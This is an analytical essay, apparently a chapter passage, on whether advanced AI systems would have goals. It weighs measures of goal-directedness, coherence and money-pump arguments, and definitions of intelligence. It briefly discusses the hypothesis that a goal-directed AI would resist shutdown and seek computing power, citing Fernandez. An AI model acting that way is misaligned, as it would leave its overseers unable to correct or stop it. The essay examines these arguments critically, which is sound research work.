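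When we say that a system is pursuing a goal, we might mean that we know so little about it that a goal is our best guess. We might also mean that the goal accurately predicts what the system will do in new situations. Arguments that an AI would resist being switched off depend on the second meaning, since an attempt to switch it off may well be a new situation for it.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned a version of Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a device directly, by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an agent by the function it optimises. They then use Bayes' rule to work out how likely it is that a system is one or the other, given only its behaviour $b$:

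$$P(\text{agent} \mid b) = \frac{P(b \mid \text{agent})\,P(\text{agent})}{P(b \mid \text{agent})\,P(\text{agent}) + P(b \mid \text{device})\,P(\text{device})}$$

Suppose we initially think something is equally likely to be an agent or a device. We then watch it take the shortest route to the same corner of a maze from several starting points. If the probability of this behaviour is 1 in 100 for an agent and 1 in 10,000 for a device, the probability that it is an agent rises to about 99%.

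Each hypothesis covers many candidates, and those with simpler descriptions count for more. This weighting penalises Shah's construction, because a utility function that singles out a long and irregular series of twitches has to specify the whole series, so it starts with a tiny probability. When Orseau and colleagues tried their method on an object moving around a small grid, it classified running in circles as the behaviour of a device and heading straight for one particular area as the behaviour of an agent.

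However, the equal starting probabilities and the language that determines which descriptions are simple are both choices. *Agents and Devices* calls its definition of agency "relative" in its subtitle, and the probabilities the definition produces are subjective.

### Measuring an animal's pursuit of food

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of how strongly a system's behaviour points to a goal, which is different from the probability that the system is an agent. The measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, compares two predictions of what the system will do. The first is based on the assumption that the system is pursuing a certain utility function with some degree of competence, and the second on the assumption that it acts at random. The score is how much more accurate the first prediction is than the second.

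To avoid assuming that only perfect agents have goals, MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of expected utility that the system could achieve. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume as little as possible about the system beyond its level of success. When the system makes one choice among $n$ options, the score of a policy $\pi$ for a utility function $U$ is

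$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(a \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right], \qquad \pi_\beta(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a,s]}.$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action, and $\beta$ a number that stands for competence. A $\beta$ of zero gives random behaviour, and an infinite $\beta$ gives perfect choices.

Consider an animal at a fork. The food is on the left half the time and on the right half the time, the animal can see where it is, and it goes to the food 90% of the time. Let the utility be +1 if it gets the food and −1 if it doesn't. We can work out the score in three steps:

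1. For a given $\beta$, the model predicts that the animal will go to the food with probability $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta})$.
2. The best prediction matches the animal's actual rate of 90%. This happens when $\beta = \ln 3$, or about 1.1.
3. Using logarithms to base 2, so that the answer is in bits, the model's average score is $0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx -0.47$. Guessing at random scores $\log_2 \tfrac12 = -1$. The difference is about 0.53 bits.

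MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which only changes the units. In their example of a mouse that heads for its cheese 80% of the time, they get 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits.

| What the animal does | Score for getting the food, in bits |
|---|---|
| Always goes to the food | 1 |
| Goes to the food 90% of the time | 0.53 |
| Goes to the food 80% of the time | 0.28 |
| Chooses at random | 0 |
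| Always turns left | 0 |
| Always goes away from the food | 1 |

The animal that always turns left is perfectly predictable, but it scores 0 because its movements have nothing to do with where the food is. So the measure distinguishes having a particular goal from merely being regular. The score in the last row makes sense because an animal that avoids the food every time has to keep track of it just as closely as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues say that anyone who dislikes this result could make the score negative for policies that do worse than chance.

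The scores depend on which outcomes we ask about. The animal that always turns left scores a full bit if we give it a utility function for turning left. More generally, every policy that involves no chance gets the maximum score for its own actions if we allow a wide enough range of utility functions. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would not be very insightful, and they recommend looking at the system's effects on the world instead. This helps, but an animal that always turns left also always ends up on the left, so a careless choice of effects could still give trivial goals a high score.

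They also tested the measure in a simulated grid, where the system had to reach a goal square without being blown over a cliff. The score for reaching the goal fell towards zero as they replaced more of the system's moves with random ones. It also fell when they made the goal area larger, even though the system still played perfectly. More policies do well when a task is easy, so success is weaker evidence that the system was aiming for the goal. The measure is best understood as measuring evidence of a goal, so a system could have a goal but score low because the goal is easy to reach.

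A theorem in the same paper shows why it is hard to tell final goals from instrumental ones. Suppose the animal's choice affects how hungry it is tonight only by affecting whether it gets the food now. Then the animal must score at least as high for getting the food as for avoiding hunger. This helps in detecting long-term goals, because they leave traces in the short term. But we can't tell from a high score for getting the food whether the animal wants food for its own sake.

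The formula also treats failures as random slips, whereas people often fail systematically. If Rosa wants to be healthy but eats a packet of biscuits every evening, she will look like someone skilfully pursuing biscuits.

### Looking for abilities inside

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo thinks that we should look at how a system thinks and not only at what it does. He agrees with Shah that utility functions are too broad a category to tell us what to expect from AGI. He argues against Dennett that the intentional stance works only if we already have a good idea of which goals a system is likely to have. We have this for people and for machines that people designed for a purpose, but we need a theory of goals to tell us whether we can extend it to a neural network with a trillion parameters. He also objects that neither approach allows for a system that is pursuing a goal but isn't taking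 the best actions to achieve it.

Maximum entropy goal-directedness partly addresses the third complaint, since an animal that goes to the food 80% of the time still gets a positive score. It doesn't address the second, because someone still has to propose food as the goal to test.

Ngo proposes six abilities that make a system goal-directed:

- **Self-awareness:** it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
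- **Planning:** it considers a wide range of possible courses of action, including long ones.
- **Consequentialism:** it judges these plans by the value of their outcomes.
- **Scale:** its choices take account of effects that are far away or far in the future.
- **Coherence:** it is united behind the plan it judges best.
- **Flexibility:** it changes its plans when circumstances change.

Each of these is a matter of degree, and a system can have a lot of one and little of another. Ngo thinks a calculator probably has none of them. A satellite navigation system might have a little consequentialism, because it sends drivers around traffic jams. Humans often have conflicting desires, so they fall short on coherence. Ngo doesn't claim the list is complete.

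Ngo distinguishes what a system does well because it was selected or designed to do it from what the system itself wants to achieve. For example, insects help build complex societies because evolution gave them the right instincts, not because they want a society. He is also wary of defining a goal as something a system represents explicitly, because it isn't clear what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly.

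Self-awareness, the first ability on Ngo's list, connects premise 1 with the claim that an AGI would understand its goals. If being goal-directed requires some self-awareness, a strongly goal-directed system must know something about itself. But a system could know that its actions affect the world without knowing what it is ultimately trying to achieve.

### Do goals depend on the observer?

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that none of these methods could measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement shows how well a system fits the framework we use to describe it rather than a property the system has on its own.

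In some of their examples, the goal makes no difference to what the system should do. If a mouse is looking for cheese in a maze that contains none, every route is equally good, so we can't tell whether it is searching or wandering. The same is true of a stone that craves cheese, or a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it turns. These cases are only a weak objection to MacDermott and colleagues' measure, which gives a score of zero when a system can't affect the outcome. MacDermott and colleagues say explicitly that a lack of evidence for a goal does not mean there is no goal.

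It is harder to say exactly what the goal is. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, the protein in it, or just to stop being hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that we can go on adding such distinctions indefinitely. We can test many of them by swapping the cheese for a different kind or by feeding the mouse first. If two descriptions of the goal imply the same behavior in every situation, it rarely matters which one we use to predict what the mouse will do.

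Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that are after the same cheese. The best move for each mouse depends on what the other will do, and that depends on what the other expects it to do. The calculation soon becomes unmanageable. This is a serious obstacle in practice, because AI systems will often deal with people and with one another. But it doesn't show that the mice have no goals, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

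A goal can be hard to identify by looking inside a system. Two systems might encode the same goal in very different ways. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system, as when a mouse finds cheese by looking for something yellow, without knowing that it is cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into groups. They then trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its weights, and it did no better than chance. But the networks only sorted points and had no outcome in the world to bring about, so the result is weak evidence about whether we could find a destination encoded in a system that plans routes.

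I think the best reply to these problems is to intervene. Even if goals look different in different systems, we can test each system separately, as the engineers did when they changed Lisbon to Porto inside the booking system. We can also offer the mouse a yellow block. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes that such tests look for mechanisms that both store information about a goal and keep it stable, in anything from simple physical systems to language models. An observer still has to choose what to test but doesn't decide the result.

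David Abel and colleagues claimed more broadly in 2025 that any measurement of a system's agency depends on a frame of reference. Part of choosing that frame is deciding where the system ends. A thermostat on its own keeps a room at whatever temperature somebody has set. If we count the thermostat and the householder as one system, that system also chooses the temperature and looks much more like an agent.

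This may well be right, but a description can depend on a frame of reference without being a matter of opinion. A passenger walking forward through a train might move at 5 kilometres per hour relative to the train and 205 relative to the ground. Both figures are correct, and everyone can agree on when she will reach the dining car. Similarly, people who draw a system's boundary differently can agree about what will happen to the room.

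Fernandez gives a similar reply about the length of descriptions. Two observers who use different programming languages will disagree about how long a description is, but by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the languages. This reply works when one explanation is vastly shorter than the other, but it helps little in close cases because, as Armstrong and Mindermann note, the fixed amount can be as large as you like.

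Rajcic and Søgaard are themselves open to using these measures as practical tools, provided that people state their assumptions.

### When premise 1 could be false

Premise 1 was that an agent does something only because it has a goal. The twitching robot is a useful test because it counts as an agent in the thin sense.

| What it takes to have a goal | Does the twitching robot have one? | Premise 1 |
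|---|---|---|
| Some utility function fits the behaviour (Shah's construction) | Yes | Trivially true |
| Some planner and reward function fit the behaviour (Armstrong and Mindermann) | Yes, but "no" fits just as well | Trivially true |
| A goal predicts the behaviour better than other explanations do (Dennett, Fernandez) | No | Could be false |
| The system is probably an agent and not a device (Orseau and colleagues) | Probably not | Could be false |
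| The system scores above zero for some outcome (MacDermott and colleagues) | Yes for its own twitches, no for anything it can't affect | Trivial or not, depending on the outcomes |
| The system has enough of certain abilities (Ngo) | No | Could be false |

The accounts in the first two rows make premise 1 safe, but they don't let us predict anything. The others let us predict more, but each allows for something that acts without a goal.

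Most of the accounts on which premise 1 could be false still don't test all of it. The premise says that an agent acts *because* it has a goal. The program that looks up its moves in a table would do well on any of the predictive tests in ordinary games, because it plays exactly as if it wanted to win. But it makes its moves because they are in the table. The wish to win belonged to whoever wrote the table, as the target belonged to Aquinas's archer. We could discover this by changing the rules or reading the program, but not by watching more ordinary games.

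## Whether consistent choice requires goals

Watching an agent may never settle whether it has a goal, but the coherence argument seems to make watching unnecessary. Someone can lead an agent with inconsistent preferences, through a series of trades it willingly accepts, into giving things up for nothing. A very intelligent agent would surely not let this happen. According to the argument, it can be sure of avoiding it only if it chooses as an expected utility maximiser would, and an expected utility maximiser has goals. Omohundro made an early version of this argument in 2007, and Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed it.

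### Ten cents a swap

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples. Suppose Rosa has these preferences, starts with an apple and 3 euros, and will pay 10 cents to swap any fruit for one she prefers. A stallholder offers her a quince for the apple, then a pear for the quince, then an apple for the pear. She accepts each swap and pays 10 cents each time. She then has an apple again but only 2.70 euros, and after ten such rounds she has an apple and no money.

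Philosophers call this a money pump. No utility function describes Rosa's preferences among the fruit, because it would have to satisfy

$$u(\text{apple}) > u(\text{pear}) > u(\text{quince}) > u(\text{apple}),$$

and no number is greater than itself.

It matters that Rosa could have seen the trades coming. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) requires that the victim of a money pump is otherwise rational and knows in advance what decisions she will face. If the stallholder had kept the third trade secret, we could blame Rosa's loss on her ignorance rather than her preferences.

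### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The argument gets much of its authority from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns an agent's preferences among lotteries, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. The theorem has four assumptions, called axioms, which must hold for all lotteries X, Y and Z:

- **Completeness:** the agent prefers X to Y, prefers Y to X, or is indifferent between them.
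- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance $p$ of X to the same chance of Y, when it would get Z otherwise.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z.

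An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function $u$ for which

$$X \succsim Y \iff \sum_o P_X(o)\,u(o) \;\ge\; \sum_o P_Y(o)\,u(o).$$

Here $X \succsim Y$ means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and $P_X(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ in lottery X. The utilities come from the agent's preferences between gambles. If the right flight has a utility of 1 and the wrong flight 0, then no flight has a utility of 0.4 when the agent is indifferent between it and a gamble with a 40% chance of the right flight and a 60% chance of the wrong one.

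The theorem itself doesn't involve losing money. To use it to make predictions about intelligent agents, we need a separate reason to think they will satisfy each axiom, and money pumps are supposed to provide that reason.

The theorem also starts from preferences, so it can't show that an agent has any. In a discussion of an AI Impacts essay, Shah said that he used to hear people go straight from "superintelligent" to "rational" to "maximises expected utility" to an AI that kills everyone. He objected that unless we assume an agent cares about something, no principle of rationality implies that it must.

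A defender could answer that a preference is just a disposition to choose one thing over another, so anything that makes choices has preferences. But then it is hard to show that anyone is inconsistent. AI Impacts imagines a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home. She ends up where she started with less money, but the airline hasn't money-pumped her, because she wanted to spend some time in Paris. Rosa might likewise have wanted a morning of swapping fruit. We can call her trades a loss only if we already know that she cares about fruit and money and not about the swapping. So the argument either rules out no behaviour, as with Shah's utility function for twitching, or assumes from the start that the agent cares about something.

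### An egg and a wedding album

Even if an agent has preferences, they must be complete for it to count as an expected utility maximiser. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that nobody has shown that an intelligent agent's preferences must be complete.

Thornley contrasts indifference with what he calls a preferential gap. If Rosa is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to either will make her prefer that one. But if she has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may well leave her just as undecided. In that case she has a preferential gap between the two, so her preferences are incomplete.

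There is a money pump for this too. Rosa starts with the egg and a dollar. Someone offers her the album for both, and since she doesn't prefer what she has, she may accept. They then offer her the egg, without the dollar, for the album. If she accepts again, she is a dollar worse off.

But nothing in her preferences required her to make either trade. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing something she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Rosa has already given up the egg and the dollar, so she would refuse the egg alone and keep the album, and she loses nothing by her own standards. He proves that this policy protects an agent from every money pump for completeness and never requires it to act against its preferences. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can work backwards from later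 choices to earlier ones.

If Thornley is right, Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms are also in doubt, because they assume completeness. Thornley checked the other theorems that people cite and found the same problem or a worse one. The complete class theorem comes closest, because it does connect maximising expected utility with avoiding dominated strategies (those that do worse than some alternative in one respect and better in none), but it too assumes complete and transitive preferences.

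Shah thought Thornley's title overstated his case, and replied with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price, positive or negative, for switching between any two possible worlds. If no loop of switches loses it money overall, and it would pay to go from the first world to the second and from the second to the third, then we would have to pay it to go back to the first. Otherwise those three switches would be a money pump. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it excludes only cycles like Rosa's fruit, while the axioms require more. Shah agreed that the theorem assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every pair of worlds. They still disagreed, mainly about what should be called a "coherence theorem".

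Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents*, disagree with Thornley about more than the name. Wentworth had once seen nothing wrong with an agent that prefers anchovy pizza when it has anchovy and mushroom when it has mushroom, and so never trades. He came to think that such an agent follows a dominated strategy, because it could commit to more complete preferences and do better even as judged by its original ones.

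For example, suppose an agent has two concerns and rejects any trade that is bad for either. Tomorrow it will receive one of two offers, with equal probability. One would add 3 points on the first concern and subtract 1 on the second, and the other would do the reverse. When the offer arrives, the agent will refuse it. But if the agent commits today to accepting whichever offer comes, it will gain an average of one point on each concern.

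This is a good reason for that agent to commit. But the agent gets into trouble because it rejects every trade that one of its concerns counts against, which Thornley's policy doesn't require. An agent could also choose the better plan here by comparing whole plans in advance, without deciding how to weigh its concerns in every other case.

Gaps in people's preferences may be more common than they look. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that the data developers use to align AI systems with human values generally hide these gaps, because the people who supply the data must always pick one alternative and can't answer that the two are incomparable. A perfectly rational person with such gaps can then appear to make mistakes.

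An agent with incomplete preferences can still have goals. Rosa would be delighted to have the egg or the album, and might go to great lengths to get either, even though she isn't an expected utility maximiser. Fitting the theorem also doesn't guarantee that an agent has goals, since the twitching robot fits it but has no goals in any useful sense.

### Would an AGI bother?

The philosopher Adam Bales accepts more of the case for completeness than Thornley does. In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025), he accepts that there are money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but thinks the argument fails anyway.

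One problem is that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The closest example is an agent that would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and would pay the same to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk, or any smaller one. This may be strange, but it doesn't guarantee a loss. Bales suggests that an AGI built to promote wellbeing might treat the suffering of infinitely many people this way.

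He also doubts that an AGI would bother to make itself immune to money pumps. Suppose three company directors vote on three plans. Alice ranks them Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Each director is consistent, but a majority prefers X to Y, a majority prefers Y to Z, and a majority prefers Z to X, so the board's preferences are circular, as Rosa's are with the fruit. Boards that vote this way seem to survive even in ruthlessly competitive markets.

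This is less surprising because anyone working a money pump would need to know about the inconsistency, want to exploit it, and control the goods in question. Someone could also cheat an agent with perfectly consistent preferences by lying to it. Making a system consistent takes effort that developers could instead spend teaching it about the stock market, where ignorance is expensive. And if the system describes the world in enough detail, calculating expected utilities exactly would take an impossible amount of computation.

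Bales does think the pressure to avoid exploitation could push AGI closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations it is likely to meet. This pressure may even be stronger than the company board example suggests, since a board can't rewrite its directors but an AGI might be able to rewrite itself.

### A force that needs something to act on

Katja Grace developed this weaker claim in her 2021 essay for AI Impacts. Although any behaviour fits some utility function, she thinks the argument can still give us reason to expect some kinds of behaviour more than others. An inconsistent agent and its makers both have a reason to make it more consistent, and more consistent agents may outcompete it.

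She imagines an assistant that signs its user up for a gym at 5 dollars a week. It upgrades her to a 7-dollar membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a one-dollar discount for limiting her to evenings. She now pays 6 dollars a week for no more than the 5-dollar membership offered. If the assistant wants her to have a good membership and to keep her money, but weighs these differently in each decision, it has a reason to change, whatever utility function we could invent for it.

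Grace also compares two parked cars. The couple in the first are enjoying sitting there. In the second, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. We expect the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off.

According to AI Impacts, an agent will reform itself only if it can detect the inconsistency, faces losses large enough to be worth its attention, and can alter its own preferences. It must also see the losses as a reason to change. Rosa could instead conclude that paying 30 cents was good because each of the three trades was good.

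Grace expects an agent that does become more consistent to end up close to where it began, only less conflicted. If it was indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it will probably settle on about twelve. It is much less likely to start wanting one particular sequence of twitches. It will also waste less, just as a company gets more done under any one chief executive than it does by cycling through three with different plans. She therefore thinks that consistency usually makes an agent pursue its goals more forcefully. She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure toward consistency is, and observes that humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years.

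Shah and Grace discussed the AI Impacts essay and found that they mostly agreed. Grace distinguished having goals weakly (having some drive towards something at least sometimes) from having them strongly (pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively). Both thought that there is some pressure on agents with weak goals to develop strong ones. Shah doubted that being intelligent leads to having goals even weakly. He found it plausible, for example, that a superintelligent expert system would not care about anything. Grace thought that the pressure towards strong goals probably disappears when an agent is not goal-directed at all.

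### Health points

Ngo thinks Grace's claim is hard to assess because nobody knows what it means for a real agent to be an expected utility maximiser on the inside. Replying to the AI Impacts essay, he compared utility to health points in a computer game, where a character dies when its points run out. We could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always better. People also die if they suffer enough damage, but it doesn't follow that they have health points.

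Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI safety researcher, answered that it would be a great advance to prove that doctors should allocate care as if patients had health points, even if the proof left "damage" undefined. Ngo agreed that such a proof might help doctors decide whom to treat first. But he wouldn't want anyone to design an artificial liver by trying to maximize its health points, and he thinks people who reason about AGI design in terms of utility make a similar mistake.

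The parked cars are a partial answer to him, since they show that a system can contain a real conflict that its behaviour doesn't yet reveal. But we know what to look for in the cars because we know what couples are like. For an unfamiliar system, Grace suggests, roughly, that we can recognise a preference by its tendency to produce actions that favour some outcomes over others in many circumstances. As Ngo points out, this brings us back to inferring preferences from behaviour.

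An assumption about simplicity may repair the coherence argument. Shah concedes that the argument works if we assume that an agent cares about something and that this something is probably simple. Fernandez gets a similar result from a test based on program length. A system passes if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as an expected utility maximiser. He expects systems that pass to seek computing power and avoid being switched off, because that is what he would do in their place. He also believes that most systems more intelligent than humans will pass, but he left his reasons for another post.

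The argument needs those reasons. Bales suggests that capable systems might have simple utility functions because these are easier to compute with, or that we could learn what to expect by studying how developers train AI today. Either could be right, but both are claims about how minds work or how people build them, and we can't derive them from the axioms.

Suppose one booking system sometimes pays 20 euros to save its traveller an hour and sometimes refuses to pay 5 for the same saving. If it wants cheap, quick journeys, both it and its developers have a reason to make it more consistent. The improved version will probably pursue such journeys more effectively. A second system chooses every click by looking it up in an enormous table. It may waste money too, and its developers may correct the table because of what they want, but the correction doesn't give the table a goal. Becoming more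 consistent also wouldn't make the first system's goal last beyond the booking.

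## Whether general intelligence includes having goals by definition

If consistency doesn't give an agent goals, perhaps intelligence does. Many people define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, so an AGI would seem to have goals by definition. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) defines intelligence as the ability to have some success at one or more desired goals. It also reports near-unanimous agreement that an AGI's learning and actions are "autonomous and goal-driven".

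But a system can be able to achieve goals without having any. A taxi driver can get to any address in the city without wanting to be there herself, since her passengers supply the destinations. Similarly, the definition implies only that an intelligent system would do well if it had a goal or were given one. Whether it implies more depends on where the goals come from in the most precise version of the definition.

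### A score for intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) started from ten definitions of human intelligence, mostly by psychologists. They noticed that the definitions tend to refer to some kind of success, and that success implies a goal. They summed up intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

In "Universal Intelligence" (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter allowed that an agent without goals might still be intelligent "in an abstract sense". They set this possibility aside because nobody could observe such intelligence and it would make no practical difference. They included goals in their definition so that they had something to measure, and didn't argue that an intelligent system without goals is impossible.

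An agent has to find out what its goal is before anyone can test how well it achieves it. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words doesn't work well even with a dog. Legg and Hutter therefore do what dog trainers do and use rewards. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a number that indicates how well it is doing. The agent's universal intelligence is

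$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

- $\pi$ is the agent's policy.
- $\mu$ is an environment, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far.
- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
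- $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so simple environments count for more.

No program can calculate $K$ for every environment, so the formula defines intelligence but is not a practical test of it. The weights are also controversial. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the weights' justification by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation of the data. More important for this section, the formula has no symbol for the agent's goal. The goal is part of $\mu$, because the environment determines what earns a reward.

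### Paid to be wrong

Legg and Hutter illustrate their framework with a game in which someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time.

Suppose the tester rewards right guesses in one version of this game and wrong guesses in the other. Each version has 100 rounds worth up to 0.01 each. If the shortest programs for the two versions are 3 and 4 bits long, their weights are 1/8 and 1/16. The two versions then contribute to a system's score as follows.

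| What the system does | Reward if right guesses pay | Reward if wrong guesses pay | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.083 |
| Always guesses one head | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.094 |
| Finds out what pays and does it | Nearly 0.50 | Nearly 0.75 | Nearly 0.109 |

The third system settles on "one head" in the first game and "no heads" in the second. It tries to be right in one game and wrong in the other because the tester rewards this, so these are assigned goals. The second system behaves as if it had a standing goal of guessing correctly, so it gets a lower score. A standing goal lowers a system's score on this measure whenever it conflicts with the reward, unless the system has some reason to pursue the reward anyway.

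Legg and Hutter make a similar point about the chess computer Deep Blue. It plays chess superbly but can't do anything else, so it scores below a crude learner that only records in a table which actions have led to reward after which observations.

The third system could be said to have a standing goal of getting rewards. Legg and Hutter say that the agent's goal is simply to maximise its reward, and that in a sense this goal is fixed. But the score depends only on what the agent does. They accept that a gigantic table of precomputed answers would be highly intelligent by their definition if it did well in enough environments. A high score may therefore justify attributing the goal of reward to a system, but it doesn't show that the system represents that goal, or what the system would do if it received no rewards.

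They also acknowledge that it is odd to put rewards in the environment, because rewards don't come from the world itself. When we touch something hot, for example, the pain comes from inside us. They think a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly, but they include it in the environment for convenience. A machine could get the same score whether the goal system was inside it or on the tester's computer. We would have good reason to call the goals the machine's own if it contained the goal system, as we contain our capacity for pain, but they would be the tester's if the system were on the tester's computer.

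In more recent work on general agents, the goals also come from outside the agent. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines the aim as a single policy that earns high rewards across many environments and tasks. The policy takes the task as an input, and Zhu assumes that the task and its reward function are given.

### Is the definition too narrow?

Müller and Cannon (2021) object that the usual argument for existential risk from AI relies on two different notions of intelligence. Its claim that AI could escape our control requires general intelligence, while its claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal requires only instrumental intelligence, which is skill at pursuing whatever goals one has. Müller and Cannon think general intelligence also includes the ability to reason about ethics and about which goals to have, according to Häggström's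 *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). Häggström would be "hard-pressed" to name any aspect of intelligence that isn't in the service of some goal, so he thinks we can view all intelligence as instrumental.

This dispute doesn't support the argument from definition. Müller and Cannon's broader notion adds an ability to think about goals, which a system could have without pursuing any particular goal. Even if every mental ability can serve some goal, it doesn't follow that every system with that ability has such a goal, just as a hammer is useful for building things whether or not anyone is building anything.

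Häggström also says it is debatable whether humans have final goals. If they don't, final goals can't be part of the definition of AGI, because that definition uses humans as the standard.

Not every definition of intelligence mentions goals. Legg and Hutter quote a statement by 52 experts who described intelligence as a very general capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience. Legg and Hutter reply that these abilities allow us to achieve goals, so their own definition already covers them. This is a reasonable defence of their measure, but people who believe, as Drexler does, that a system could reason and plan without goals of its own can accept it too.

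### What a general agent must know

We can learn little from a definition about what goes on inside a general agent, but we might learn more from a theorem proved in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025). The theorem is that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works.

They assume an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can always see its current state and can get from any state to any other. The probability that an action will have a certain result never changes. The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, which takes a goal and the history so far as inputs and returns an action. A goal can be to reach a certain state, either at the next step or eventually. It can also be a sequence of such sub-goals, or a choice between sequences. For example, someone might tell a maintenance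 robot either to repair a machine in a series of steps or to find an engineer. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth $n$, it must satisfy

$$P(\text{success}) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,P(\text{success of the best possible agent}).$$

If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works or was trained, and they don't require its preferences to satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.

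A world model here is a set of estimates of the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state will lead to a given next state. The theorem says that we can work out these estimates from the agent's policy, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If the true probability is 0.7 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.10 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 51, and about 0.03 for one that can handle depth 501.

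To recover the world model, we make the agent choose between two alternatives. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, gives a step-by-step account of the method. Suppose we want to know how often a sticky door opens when a robot pushes it. We could give the robot this goal: either step to the left and then have the door open at most $k$ times in ten pushes, or step to the right and then have it open more than $k$ times. The robot can't make the door any less sticky, so all it can do is choose the more likely alternative with its first step. If the door opens 70% of the time, a perfect robot will behave like this:

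1. When $k$ is 6, it steps to the right, because there is a 65% chance that the door will open more than six times.
2. When $k$ is 7, it steps to the left, because there is a 62% chance that the door will open at most seven times.

From these two steps, we can infer that the door opens between 64% and 74% of the time. We could get a better estimate by asking about more pushes, and build the whole world model by asking similar questions about every action in every state.

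Richens and colleagues' proof assumes that the agent never chooses at random. Cifuentes extended it to agents that do, as long as $\delta$ is less than a half, and to environments that the agent can't fully observe. The second extension is weaker than it sounds, because the goals still refer to the real state of the world, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that an agent might not need to know how the world works if its goals referred only to what it observes.

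Agents that look only one step ahead are an exception. A robot that has to open the door with its next action needs to know only that pushing is more likely to work than any other action. It will push whether pushing works 90% of the time or 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover the probabilities from such an agent's policy, even if the agent were perfect at achieving its immediate goals.

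They also tested the method on agents they trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem didn't guarantee anything about its world model. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average, and their accuracy improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

So competence across many assigned goals requires a world model, but having one doesn't show that an agent is planning anything. Richens and colleagues caution that they have shown only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The goals in the theorem also all come from outside the agent. Without a goal, a goal-conditioned policy doesn't select any action, just as a satellite navigation system shows no route until somebody enters a destination.

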